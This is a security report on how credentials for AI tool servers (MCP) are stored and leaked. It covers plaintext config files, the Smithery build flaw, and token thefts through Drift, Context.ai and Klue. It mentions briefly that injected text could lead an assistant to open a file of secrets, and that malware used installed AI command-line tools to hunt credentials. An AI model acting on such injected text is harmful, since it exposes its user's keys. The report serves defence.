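Suppose Ana adds two local tool servers to her assistant, one for a ticket tracker and one for a database. The tracker's website gives her an API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who has it, usually until someone revokes it. She pastes it into the assistant's configuration file, along with the database password:

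```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tickets":  { "command": "ticket-server",
                  "env": { "TICKET_KEY": "..." } },
    "database": { "command": "db-server",
                  "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "..." } }
  }
}
```

When the assistant starts, it launches each server and passes it the values under "env" as environment variables, which are named settings a program receives at start-up. The ticket server then adds the key to its requests to the tracker, so the key never needs to be passed to the language model.

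But most programs that Ana runs have her permissions, so they can read this file too. If her assistant can open files, an attacker could use injected text to tell it to open this one.

The file also tends to get copied. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a security company's survey of 14 AI tools, found that VS Code can upload the tool-server settings of the coding assistant Cline, including any keys, to the cloud when a user turns on settings synchronisation. Teams share other configuration files on purpose. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads a file named ".mcp.json" from the project folder, which developers are supposed to keep in version control. A key committed in that file stays in the project's history even if someone later deletes it.

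A configuration file can instead refer to an environment variable by name, which makes the file safe to share. But the variable's value often comes from another plaintext file, named ".env".

### Why the habit persists

API keys sit in configuration files because pasting one in takes a minute and there is often no alternative. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published in April 2025 by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that many tool servers ask for API keys because the upstream service doesn't support OAuth.

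MCP's OAuth rules cover only servers reached over HTTP, and a configuration file is the easiest way to put credentials in a local server's environment.

Developers also copy examples. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that almost all the first sample servers used simple, long-lived credentials, such as a classic GitHub token or a database password. The maintainers later corrected the samples, but by then thousands of developers had followed the pattern.

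Skverer, who works for the credential-security company Astrix, also tried to count how many servers rely on such credentials. The study collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README, the page of instructions for users:

| What the README indicated | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| A static API key or access token | about 53% |
| OAuth | about 8.5% |
| Credentials of a type the model couldn't identify | 26.4% |

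Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables. The true share of static credentials could be well above 53%, because the model couldn't classify many of the servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real tool server, so the percentages appear to be based on fewer than 4,000 servers. The sample also favoured repositories with many stars, and a README shows what a developer recommends rather than what users do.

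A larger count by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro supports this. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* found that 9,294 of 19,402 servers (48%) recommended a ".env" file for secrets. Netwrix cites this as evidence that almost half of servers store credentials in plaintext, which slightly overstates the finding because the study counted recommendations, not actual storage. Static keys are less common on remote servers, where Zhou and colleagues found them on 29%.

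### What Trail of Bits found

Trail of Bits found that the configuration file of Anthropic's Claude Desktop was world-readable on macOS, so every account on the computer could read it. The official tool servers for GitLab, Google Maps and the Postgres database took their credentials from files like this one.

Some users typed keys into the chat instead and relied on the model to pass them along. The keys then became part of the conversation, and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved their conversation logs in world-readable files.

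A community-built server for the design tool Figma had both problems. It accepted a token through the chat and saved it in a world-readable file. On some machines, other accounts could also change that file, so an attacker could replace Ana's token with one for the attacker's own Figma account. She might then save confidential designs there without noticing.

World-readable files matter most on shared computers. To read one, another account also needs access to the folders above it, so the file may be less exposed than it appears from its permissions. Tightening the permissions is worthwhile, but it doesn't stop a malicious program running under Ana's own account from reading the file.

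### What the products do now

Netwrix reported that, as of May 2026, Claude Desktop still kept tool-server settings in plaintext, often in a world-readable file. Cursor and Windsurf used the same kind of settings file, and Netwrix still listed Cursor's readable conversation logs as a known issue.

Developers can also package a tool server as a Claude Desktop extension, which is safer because the application encrypts the extension's keys with help from the operating system. But Cyata's *A sequel to our MCP security deep-dive* reports that this encryption didn't protect one extension's keys from another. A malicious extension could copy another extension's encrypted key into its own settings, and after a restart Claude Desktop would decrypt the key and give it to the malicious extension.

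In May 2025, VS Code began allowing a placeholder in its configuration file in place of the key. The editor asks for the key once, then encrypts and stores it. VS Code (2025) announced this as a way to share configurations safely. However, according to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the portable ".mcp.json" format doesn't support these prompts, and the editor doesn't forward servers that need them to sessions run by GitHub's Copilot agent. The same page warns that "a personal configuration file is not a secret store".

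Moving between products can remove this protection without warning. In March 2026, Piotr_Olchawa asked on Cursor's forum, in *Secure secret handing for MCPs*, how to use VS Code's prompts in Cursor, because the company's security team didn't want keys in the file. The reply said that Cursor ignores the prompts without reporting an error.

### Keys in public repositories

The security company GitGuardian scans public GitHub commits for secrets such as keys and passwords. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%.

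GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked at the time. The true number of working secrets may be higher, because many services offer no automatic way to test a key. GitGuardian partly blames official set-up guides, because popular ones still showed users how to put a Figma key in the command that starts the server, or a full Postgres password in the server's settings.

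These secrets are less than 0.1% of the total. An earlier scan by GitGuardian also suggests that tool-server developers are only slightly more careless than others. It found leaked secrets in 202 of 3,829 tool-server repositories, or about 5%, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories. The 24,008 secrets are still a problem for their owners, who may have exposed a production database or a paid account.

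Many owners don't react when a key leaks. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Replacing a key can be hard because people copy keys into build systems and other projects that stop working when the key changes.

### What a thief gets from each replacement

There are four common alternatives to a key in a configuration file. All of them help if someone copies the configuration file, but they differ when malicious code runs under Ana's account:

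| Where the credential comes from | What a copied configuration file contains | What code running as Ana may get |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration file itself | Every key in it | Every key in it |
| The operating system's credential store | A reference or an encrypted value | The key, from the store or the running server |
| A secrets manager, at start-up | A reference | The key, and any other secret Ana's machine may fetch |
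| A local proxy that adds the key | The proxy's address | Use of the key, or the key itself if the proxy runs as Ana |
| Browser sign-in | The server's address | An access token, and often a refresh token |

**Credential stores.** Windows, macOS and most Linux desktops have a built-in store that encrypts secrets. Oliveira and Fiser wanted to use one with Claude Desktop, but found no way for its configuration file to refer to a stored key. They wrote a small program, or wrapper, to fill the gap:

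1. Ana saves the key in the credential store once.
2. In the configuration file, she replaces the key with a placeholder and the server's start command with the wrapper's.
3. When the assistant starts the wrapper, it fetches the key from the store.
4. The wrapper launches the real tool server and gives it the key as an environment variable.

Someone who steals a backup of the configuration file now gets only the placeholder. But the key is still in the running server's environment, which other programs under the same account can often read, and those programs may also be able to get the key directly from the store. Netwrix describes this weakness in VS Code, where any process running as the user can access the encryption key for stored secrets.

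A better design limits where a stored key can be used. According to *Keychain credential storage*, Grafana's command-line tool ties each stored credential to one configuration file and one destination, so the credential doesn't work from a copy of the file. This would stop the simple copying that Cyata described, although the tool sometimes falls back to a plaintext file.

**Secrets managers.** Astrix's wrapper works much like Oliveira and Fiser's, but it fetches the key from Amazon's secrets manager, a central service that a company controls. An administrator can replace the key there without editing files on every laptop. The wrapper keeps the key out of stored files but still puts it in the server's environment, so Skverer's claim that the tool ensures no exposed secrets exist on the machine is true only of the files. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't narrow a key's permissions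 or shorten its lifetime.

The wrapper also has to prove its identity to the secrets manager. If it does this with a cloud credential from a file in Ana's home folder, malicious code can use that credential too. The damage could be worse than before if the credential opens secrets that Ana never had on her laptop.

A **local proxy** is a program on the same machine that holds the API key, so neither the agent nor the tool server has it. One of them sends the proxy a request without the key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. Injected text can't make the agent reveal a key that the agent can't read. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cautions that the hidden keys still work for anyone who obtains them.

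If the proxy runs under a separate account, malicious code can't simply read its files, but it may still be able to send the proxy requests. A proxy that serves every program on the machine is another confused deputy, so it needs to check which program sent each request and accept only the destinations and operations that the agent needs. An attacker who gets past these checks can use the key only while Ana's computer is running, whereas a copied key works from anywhere at any time.

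**Browser sign-in.** Ana can sometimes replace the local server with a remote one and sign in through her browser. She then has no upstream key to paste, and the assistant receives a token that usually expires. (The remote server's operator now holds the upstream credential.)

The assistant still has to store its token. *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*, from the developers of the secrets tool SecretSpec, describes a check of Claude Code 2.1.257 on Linux. After the user signed in to several remote tool servers, the access tokens were in a plaintext file that only the user's account could read. This matches Anthropic's *Authentication* page, which says Claude Code stores tokens in the encrypted Keychain on macOS but in a file on Linux and Windows. It also uses the file on a Mac if the Keychain rejects the token. OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets users choose the system's credential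 store for such tokens.

Expiry limits the damage from a stolen access token only if the thief doesn't also get a refresh token. Netwrix reports that access tokens for Claude Code's own login last about an hour, but the refresh token stored with them lasts much longer and works on another computer. Claude Code can also create a one-year token for automated jobs, so a browser sign-in doesn't always lead to a short-lived credential.

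### Malicious code under the user's account

In 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a package that many developers use to build software. According to Ganesan, the code stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, and it used AI command-line tools already installed on them to search for secrets.

GitGuardian analysed data from a later attack of this kind, called Shai-Hulud 2, and found 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so moving Ana's key from the configuration file to a credential store may leave seven other copies. (More than half of the machines were automated build systems, not personal computers.)

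Tool servers can carry malicious code too, since many are packages that an assistant downloads and runs. No storage method protects a key from the server that needs it. If the ticket server turns malicious, it gets the ticket key, but it shouldn't also get the database password, as it can when both are in one readable file.

Preventing that requires a boundary between programs that run under the same account. On macOS and Linux, VS Code can run a local tool server in a sandbox that blocks chosen files and network addresses. The user has to turn the sandbox on and list the files to block. The editor then approves the server's tool calls automatically. A sandboxed ticket server can't read the database password if Ana has blocked the file that holds it, but nobody confirms what the server does in the ticket tracker.

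Ganesan proposes storing agents' keys in secure hardware that won't release them and having a separate program control their use. Malicious code couldn't copy such a key, but it might try to get the program to sign a request. The program would refuse any process it hadn't launched, though Ganesan admits this check is weaker on systems that can't reliably show where a process came from. Nobody has fully built the design yet, and upstream services that accept only API keys would still require them.

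## What can an attacker reach by breaking into a platform that hosts tool servers?

If Ana replaces a local tool server with a hosted one, she no longer has to keep its keys on her laptop, but she still has to send them to the hosted server. The company that runs that server may run thousands of others. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian found that a faulty build setting at one such company, Smithery, could give an attacker control of more than 3,000 applications and access to keys that customers sent to those applications.

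### How one build setting exposed Smithery

Smithery runs a catalogue of tool servers and hosts many of them itself. A developer submits a GitHub repository, and Smithery builds the code into an image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The developer also supplies the build instructions, so Smithery's build machine runs instructions written by strangers.

GitGuardian submitted a test server and got from there to a customer-side key in five steps. A different control could have interrupted each one:

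1. A configuration file specified which folder to include in the build. Smithery accepted any folder, so GitGuardian chose the one above its own code. Smithery could have stopped the attack here by rejecting any path outside the submitted repository.
2. The chosen folder was the home directory of the account that ran the builds. GitGuardian's first build sent out a list of the files there, and the second sent out a file containing a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that Smithery used. A fresh build environment without any stored credentials would have left nothing to steal.
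3. The build machine needed the token to upload finished images to Fly.io's image registry, but the token also allowed its holder to control running machines. Fly.io uses one type of credential for both jobs, and only the permissions attached to it differ. A token that could only upload images would have kept GitGuardian away from the machines.
4. The token worked for an account with 3,243 applications, and GitGuardian used it to run a harmless command with full administrator rights on one machine. Separate accounts would have limited how far the token reached. Even groups of 100 applications would have put 97% of them out of its range.
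5. GitGuardian recorded the traffic arriving at one hosted server and found an API key for the search company Brave in a client's request. If a separate service had added the key after the request left the tool server, the key would never have been on that machine.

The control in step 5 is weaker than the others. Like a local proxy, it would have stopped an attacker who controlled the tool server from copying the key, but not from using it.

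GitGuardian discovered the faulty setting on 10 June 2025, had the full attack working on 13 June and told Smithery the same day. Smithery replaced the token and deployed a partial fix on 14 June, then completed the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account four months later and said it had found no evidence of malicious use.

### One captured key and thousands of possible ones

GitGuardian showed that the token could list the account's applications and run commands as an administrator. GitGuardian also captured one API key, but doesn't say whether it belonged to a customer or to a test account.

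The larger claim, that an attacker could have stolen the secrets of thousands of clients for hundreds of services, is a reasonable inference, since the same method should have worked on the other servers. But the attacker would have had to repeat the recording on each server and wait for clients to send keys. Some servers may have had no users or needed no key.

The number of servers is also approximate. French (2025) uses a round figure in the headline *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*. GitGuardian counted all 3,243 applications in the account, most of which were tool servers, though some ran parts of Smithery's own service. GitGuardian overstates the finding when it writes in its summary that the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers", because the researchers showed only that an attacker could have compromised them.

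Besides stealing keys, an attacker who controlled a hosted server could have added instructions to its answers, which customers' agents would then have read. These instructions could have affected people who never sent the server a key.

### One store or a thousand?

The Smithery case seems to be a reason not to keep so many credentials within reach of one company. Whether customers would be safer if their credentials were kept separately depends on how often attackers break in.

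Suppose 1,000 customers each link five services, which makes 5,000 credentials. A platform could keep them all in one store, or each customer could run a separate store with five. Assume that every store has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, that these chances are independent, and that a break-in exposes everything in the store. The expected number of stolen credentials is the same either way:

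```
One store:      0.02 × 5,000      = 100 a year
1,000 stores:   1,000 × 0.02 × 5  = 100 a year
```

Ana's own risk is also the same, at 2% a year, but the losses are distributed differently. With one store, there is a 98% chance each year that attackers steal nothing and a 2% chance that they steal all 5,000 credentials at once. With 1,000 stores, both of those outcomes are almost impossible. In about 95% of years, attackers would steal between 60 and 140 credentials.

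Losing many credentials at once is harder to handle than losing a few at a time. If 200 of the customers work for one employer, separate stores would expose about four of them in an average year, and the employer could help each one in turn. A break-in at the shared store would expose all 200 together. The thief could start using the most valuable credentials before their owners had replaced them, and the upstream services would have to process thousands of revocations quickly.

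### More attackers, better defenders

The assumption of equal chances is unrealistic because attackers have more reason to target a store with 5,000 credentials than one with five. A company that specializes in managing credentials may also protect them better than 1,000 customers whose main business is something else.

Let *n* be the number of serious attempts on a store each year and *s* the chance that any one of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is:

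```
q = 1 − (1 − s)^n
```

The following figures are invented to show how the two effects work against each other:

| Arrangement | Attempts per store | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a break-in per store | Expected stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small stores | 1 | 2% | 2% | 100 |
| One store that attracts more attackers | 20 | 2% | 33% | about 1,660 |
| The same store with a better defence | 20 | 0.05% | 1% | about 50 |

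With 20 times as many attempts, the central store has to be about 20 times harder to break into to match the small ones. In this example, it breaks even when roughly 0.1% of attempts succeed. Even if the specialist keeps the rate below that, an attacker who succeeds still gets everything in the store.

The formula probably exaggerates the effect of extra attackers on a well-maintained platform, because real attackers' attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failures, and 20 of them trying the same blocked route are not much more dangerous than one.

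There is some evidence that credential stores attract attackers. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on three kinds of AI system, including a LiteLLM gateway, and found that the attackers wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power to sell. But almost any server has computing power worth stealing, and three cases without a comparison group can't establish how much extra attention a larger credential store gets.

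Attackers also target small credential stores. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes decoy servers that the security company Wiz set up to observe attackers. The decoys recorded credential theft, unauthorized commands and cryptocurrency mining, although they protected no real customers. Targets are also easy to find. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), the internet-scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. Common cloud platforms give each server a public address without requiring authentication, so an inexperienced developer can expose a server by forgetting to add authentication.

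### How well do amateurs do?

A February 2026 scan by Wiz gives a rough idea of how people configure their own gateways. Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, and 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. On 191 of those, the operator hadn't set a key, so the gateway would have accepted any key. Anyone with administrator access could read every model provider's API key on the server (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways*, 2026).

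If the same share of the 1,000 small stores had this fault, about 96 customers would have left some 480 credentials open to anyone who had read the setup guide. A specialist would expose more than that on average only if it were very careless.

That comparison is only suggestive, because the scan covered gateways visible from the internet and some may have been tests. Wiz found more than 85,000 LiteLLM instances in August, but most appeared to be decoys or test systems, so there is no newer rate to compare. The software is also partly to blame, because LiteLLM's guide still contained the example key in September, with a comment telling operators to replace it, and older versions gave every caller administrator rights if no key was set.

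A specialist can also respond for every customer at once. In October 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in a tool server that the German web host Mittwald ran for its customers. According to David's *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (2026), the attacker read session tokens, each of which gave access to every project its owner could access. When Mittwald noticed, it switched off the server and revoked all the tokens. If a thousand operators had each run their own server, each would have had to discover the attack and do the same.

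The breach went unnoticed for eight days. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacker compromised 56 customer projects. The timeline in *Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026) shows that the attacker first tested the flaw six days before exploiting it. Having professionals run the platform sped up the response once it began, but it didn't prevent the theft.

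### When a thousand stores fall together

Separate stores avoid a total loss only if attackers have to break into them separately. If all 1,000 customers run the same program, one flaw in it may expose them all. A malicious update can do the same without any attack on individual customers. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* connects a compromise of the LiteLLM package with leaked data from more than 2,500 organisations, which had little in common beyond their software.

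Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a shared flaw opens all 1,000 stores, in addition to the 2% chance of an ordinary break-in at each. The expected loss rises from 100 credentials to about 149, and the chance of losing every credential rises from practically zero to about 1%. Customers could then suffer much the same disaster as with a central store, but would have no central operator to revoke their tokens.

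On Smithery, customers' servers ran as separate applications, but one token controlled them all. A customer judging a platform therefore needs to know how many separate break-ins an attack would require, which may have little to do with the number of machines or databases.

An operator can raise that number without giving up central management.

### Isolation for each customer

A platform has to isolate customers from each other everywhere their data could mix. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists shared credential caches, processes that keep data from an earlier request, and logs that another customer's staff can read. In each case, one customer's request may return another customer's data even though nobody has stolen a password.

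Running a separate process for each customer prevents many of these mix-ups. One of October's flaws in the official TypeScript library could send a client's results to someone else, but the flaws affected only software that communicated over HTTP. According to KIberblick, local servers that used standard input and output were safe. These servers normally have only one client.

An attacker with administrator rights on a machine can usually read the memory of every process on it, because the processes share an operating system. Separate virtual machines are a stronger barrier than separate processes. But neither would have helped at Smithery, where the attacker could enter through the system that managed the machines.

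The management system therefore needs limits too. It has to start, stop and update servers, but it rarely needs to run arbitrary commands on them or record their traffic. An operator could keep those powers in a separate emergency account for each customer that staff could open only with a second person's approval. Repairs would take longer, and the operator would have to maintain 1,000 sets of permissions, probably using software that would itself become a target.

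### Encryption keys that the customer holds

Encrypting the store protects it against someone who copies the database, unless the key is in the same place. A customer can keep that key in a vault under their own control. For Ana's company, this could work as follows:

1. The platform generates a random data key and encrypts the company's tokens with it.
2. It sends the data key to the company's vault, which encrypts it with a master key that never leaves the vault. The platform stores only the encrypted data key.
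3. When Ana makes a call, the platform asks the vault to decrypt the data key. The vault checks the platform's permission and records the request.
4. The platform decrypts Ana's token, uses it and deletes the decrypted copies from memory.

An attacker who copies the platform's database gets encrypted tokens and encrypted data keys. Each customer has a different master key, so breaking into one vault doesn't expose the others.

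An attacker who controls the running platform can still use the vault to decrypt data keys, because the requests come from a permitted program. The company's log may reveal the attack, for example if the platform requests 200 employees' tokens at three in the morning, and the company can then cut off access without waiting for the operator. If the platform keeps decrypted data keys in memory to save time, the attacker can use them without creating a log entry.

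The data company CData offers a related arrangement, in which the customer's vault stores the credentials themselves and records every time the platform reads one. Johnson (2026) acknowledges in *How Secure Is Your MCP Gateway?* that the vault feature currently works only with shared credentials, so customers have to choose between it and separate credentials for each user. Those that choose the vault get a better record of credential use, but also the drawbacks of a shared account.

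An operator whose customers don't want to run vaults can divide a key among several servers. The simplest version uses two. The operator picks a random value *r* of the same length as the key *k* and combines the two bit by bit:

```
Server A stores:  r
Server B stores:  k XOR r
To recover k:     r XOR (k XOR r) = k
```

Either value alone reveals nothing about the key. Secret sharing generalizes this by dividing a secret among *L* servers so that any *t* of them can recover it, while a thief with data from *t* − 1 learns nothing. *Quantifying the Cost of Privately Storing Data in Distributed Storage Systems* (2022) gives the total storage required as *L* times the size of the secret. A 32-byte key on three servers therefore takes 96 bytes, so storage isn't an obstacle.

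Dividing a key among three servers protects it only if the servers are independent. If one administrator token opens all three, as Fly.io's token did at Smithery, an attacker with that token can collect every part of the key. The platform also has to reassemble the key before using it, and an attacker on the machine that does so can copy it.

### Separate credentials for building and running

A build machine that runs customers' instructions should have as little access as possible. It needs permission to upload one finished image, and a different service can then use its own credential to start that image. The second service never runs the customer's build instructions, so a malicious build can't directly reach the credential that controls the machines.

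An attacker who steals a build token that can overwrite any image in the registry could replace Ana's calendar server with an altered copy and wait for the platform to restart it, even if the token gives no other access. Each build should get a token that works only for one customer's images and expires when the build ends. The service that starts the servers should also check that each image is the exact one the approved build produced.

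CData's own staff write and maintain its connectors, and customers can't build or run code on its infrastructure. This removes the route used to break into Smithery, but customers have to wait for CData to support a service they need. Johnson, whose article promotes the product, also attributes some of Smithery's faults to shared gateways in general, including a lack of access controls for individual users. But the shared company gateway that Kumar and colleagues described did check each user's access.

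Test systems need the same separation from live ones. In November 2026, the blockchain infrastructure company Chainstack disclosed that an attacker had entered through a test environment, where an MCP server without authentication had administrator rights over a cluster of machines. The attacker later used compromised machine identities to reach parts of the live system and a network key to reach its database, according to EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data*. Keeping the live system's identities and keys out of the test environment could have confined the break-in to that environment.

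### Tokens fetched for a single call

A tool server can get an access token for Ana's calendar from a separate service, often called a token broker, each time she makes a request. It can then delete the token instead of storing it between calls. The broker keeps the refresh tokens, or gets new access tokens through token exchange.

Suppose an attacker controls the tool servers for an hour in which 40 of the 1,000 customers each call one service. The attacker sees 40 tokens, compared with 5,000 if the servers stored every token. The advantage of not storing tokens shrinks the longer the attack lasts. Mittwald took eight days to notice its attacker, and in that time most regular users would probably have made a call.

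The broker must require more than a tool server's request before releasing a token, or the attacker could request all 5,000. It should require the verified tool-server token that came with Ana's call and release only a calendar token for Ana. For a scheduled job, which runs without a call from Ana, the broker needs a record of what she approved and should refuse requests outside it.

This design moves the refresh tokens from the tool servers to the broker. That is still an improvement if the broker is a small program that runs no customer code and accepts only a few kinds of request, because an attacker then has fewer ways in. The operator can also encrypt the tokens with customer-held keys, so that someone who copies the broker's database can't read them.

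An attacker can still get around these barriers through the operator's software updates. Someone who can change the program on every tool server can make it copy each token as it arrives, however carefully the broker released it. Requiring two people to approve each update makes this harder for an attacker who has stolen one employee's access. Releasing each update to a few customers first gives the operator a chance to notice unexpected connections before an altered program reaches everyone else.

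## What happened when tokens held by AI integrations were stolen?

GitGuardian reported the weakness at Smithery before anyone is known to have exploited it, but in two other cases attackers stole tokens and used them. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens held by Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, to copy records from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. In 2026, an attacker used a token held by Context.ai, a small AI vendor, to get into the hosting platform Vercel and reach secrets that belonged to Vercel's customers.

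Both vendors held OAuth tokens for users' accounts at other companies, as remote tool servers often do. A thief can use these tokens directly, whichever protocol the vendor's software used, so the thefts are relevant evidence about MCP tool servers even though neither was an attack on MCP. The companies mentioned no MCP tool server or flaw in the protocol when they described the thefts.

### From a GitHub account to Drift's tokens

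Drift is a chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. An administrator set up the connection by opening Drift's settings, signing in to Salesforce and authorizing access, and Drift then kept the tokens.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises what the security company Mandiant found when it investigated:

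1. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs.
2. In the same months they explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They used GitHub personal access tokens to search for secrets, and they copied secrets from environment variables.
3. They entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.
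4. They used these tokens to read the customers' data.

Salesloft did not say how the attacker got into its GitHub account, as Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* points out, or how the attacker moved from GitHub to AWS. One guess is that the stolen secrets included a cloud key, which would have been enough. Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, so the attacker had about four and a half months before the first known use of a customer's token on 8 August.

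Salesloft first told customers, incorrectly, that the theft affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's threat researchers added to their advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration. The attacker had used some of these tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to other accounts at the same company. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

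Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Later accounts often drop "potentially". Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, for example, describes the critical applications of more than 700 organisations as compromised. The original wording is safer, because a stolen token didn't always give the attacker access.

### Searching support tickets for more keys

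The attacker's main aim was probably to find more credentials. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and then searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing data. Keys usually get into a customer database unintentionally, for example when someone asking for technical help pastes keys or logs into a support ticket, and many companies store those tickets in Salesforce.

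Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that had Drift's chat agent on its website, published the most detailed account from a victim:

| Date in August 2025 | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 9 | Tested an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, which turned out to be invalid |
| 12 | Entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of record in it |
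| 13 and 14 | Studied the structure of support cases, counted accounts and users, and looked up the limits on automated requests |
| 16 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 | Switched to another internet address, copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job |

Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from other logs after the attacker deleted the job. The stolen data included the text of the cases and customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

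The attacker used one Salesforce connection to obtain 104 more tokens, some perhaps from people who had never heard of Drift. A thief can therefore get more than a count of the tokens in a vendor's store would suggest.

Salesloft announced that it had "detected a security issue" in Drift but didn't say what it had noticed. On 20 August, it worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. By then the attacker had been using them for at least ten days and had finished with Cloudflare. Cloudflare did not know that the revocation concerned it until Salesloft and Salesforce told it on 23 August, six days after the attacker exported its data. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion continues to 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline.

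### A stolen token that didn't work

The sign-in company Okta also used Drift, and the attacker tried to access Okta's Salesforce account with a stolen token. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attempts failed mainly because Okta accepted such connections only from certain IP addresses.

This explanation is convincing because Salesloft says that Drift's real traffic came from a known set of addresses, while the attacker used others, including exit points of the anonymity network Tor. But few companies had set up the same restriction. CyberScoop attributes this to the manual work involved, since a company needs information and support from every vendor whose software connects to its data. The restriction fails if an attacker sends requests from the vendor's own servers.

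### An employee signs up for an AI office suite

In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, in which AI agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications, using another company's service to connect to them. The product was for consumers, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) and the security bulletin from Vercel (2026) together give this sequence:

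1. The employee connected their Vercel Google Workspace account and granted "Allow All" permissions.
2. In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the consumer product.
3. The intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens for some of the product's users. Context.ai learned this only in April, partly from information that Vercel provided.
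4. The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, and took over the employee's account there.
5. That account led to the employee's Vercel account, and from there the intruder reached an internal Vercel environment. They listed and decrypted environment variables that customers stored with Vercel.

Context.ai is the source for the first three steps and Vercel for the last. For the fourth, Context.ai describes the token and Vercel describes the takeover, but neither explains how the token led to the takeover. An OAuth token normally lets a program make certain requests and doesn't by itself give someone control of an account. If the token gave access to the employee's mail, the attacker might have found sign-in links or password-reset messages there and used them to take over other accounts.

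Vercel traces the incident to the break-in at Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access. Both are right, because the attack needed both the stolen token and the permissions it carried.

Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of customers whose variables the intruder had obtained, and later found a few more compromised accounts. It gives no totals. It warned that the wider compromise of Context.ai's Google application may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Vercel declared its own incident closed on 16 October 2026.

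How the intruder first got into Context.ai is less certain. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to about February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected a system at Context.ai. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* adds that the malware was bundled with a cheat for the online game Roblox that an employee had downloaded, and that it exposed company credentials. The timing fits an intrusion discovered in March, but Context.ai and Vercel don't confirm any of this in their statements, or that anyone sold the stolen data.

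### Why variables marked sensitive fared differently

Vercel runs web applications for its customers. Customers save the database passwords and API keys these applications need as environment variables, which they can mark as "sensitive".

Vercel can decrypt an ordinary variable and show its value after the customer has saved it. The intruder reached systems that could do this, so encryption in storage didn't protect the values. Sensitive variables can't be read back, and there is no evidence that the intruder accessed them, according to Arcade, a company that sells software for connecting agents to other services.

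The ordinary variables were labelled "non-sensitive" because nobody had marked them as sensitive, so a customer who had never noticed the setting could have had a production database password among them. Vercel advised customers to replace any API keys, tokens, database credentials and signing keys stored in these variables. It has since said that it is introducing stronger defaults.

Someone who can change the code of the customer's application can still get the value of a sensitive variable, because the application receives it. Vercel also told customers to look for suspicious deployments, meaning new versions of their applications that they hadn't released themselves.

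Tool servers could use the same kind of protection for stored tokens. Ana's calendar server needs to attach her token to requests, but no employee needs to see it and no administration page needs to display it. If the operator provides no function for reading tokens back, an intruder with an employee's account has to find another way to extract them.

### A similar theft at Klue

In June 2026, an attacker stole tokens from Klue, which, according to Salesforce Ben, provides an AI platform for tracking competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how the attacker used a stolen GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' other software. The code collected credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker had obtained the GitHub token.

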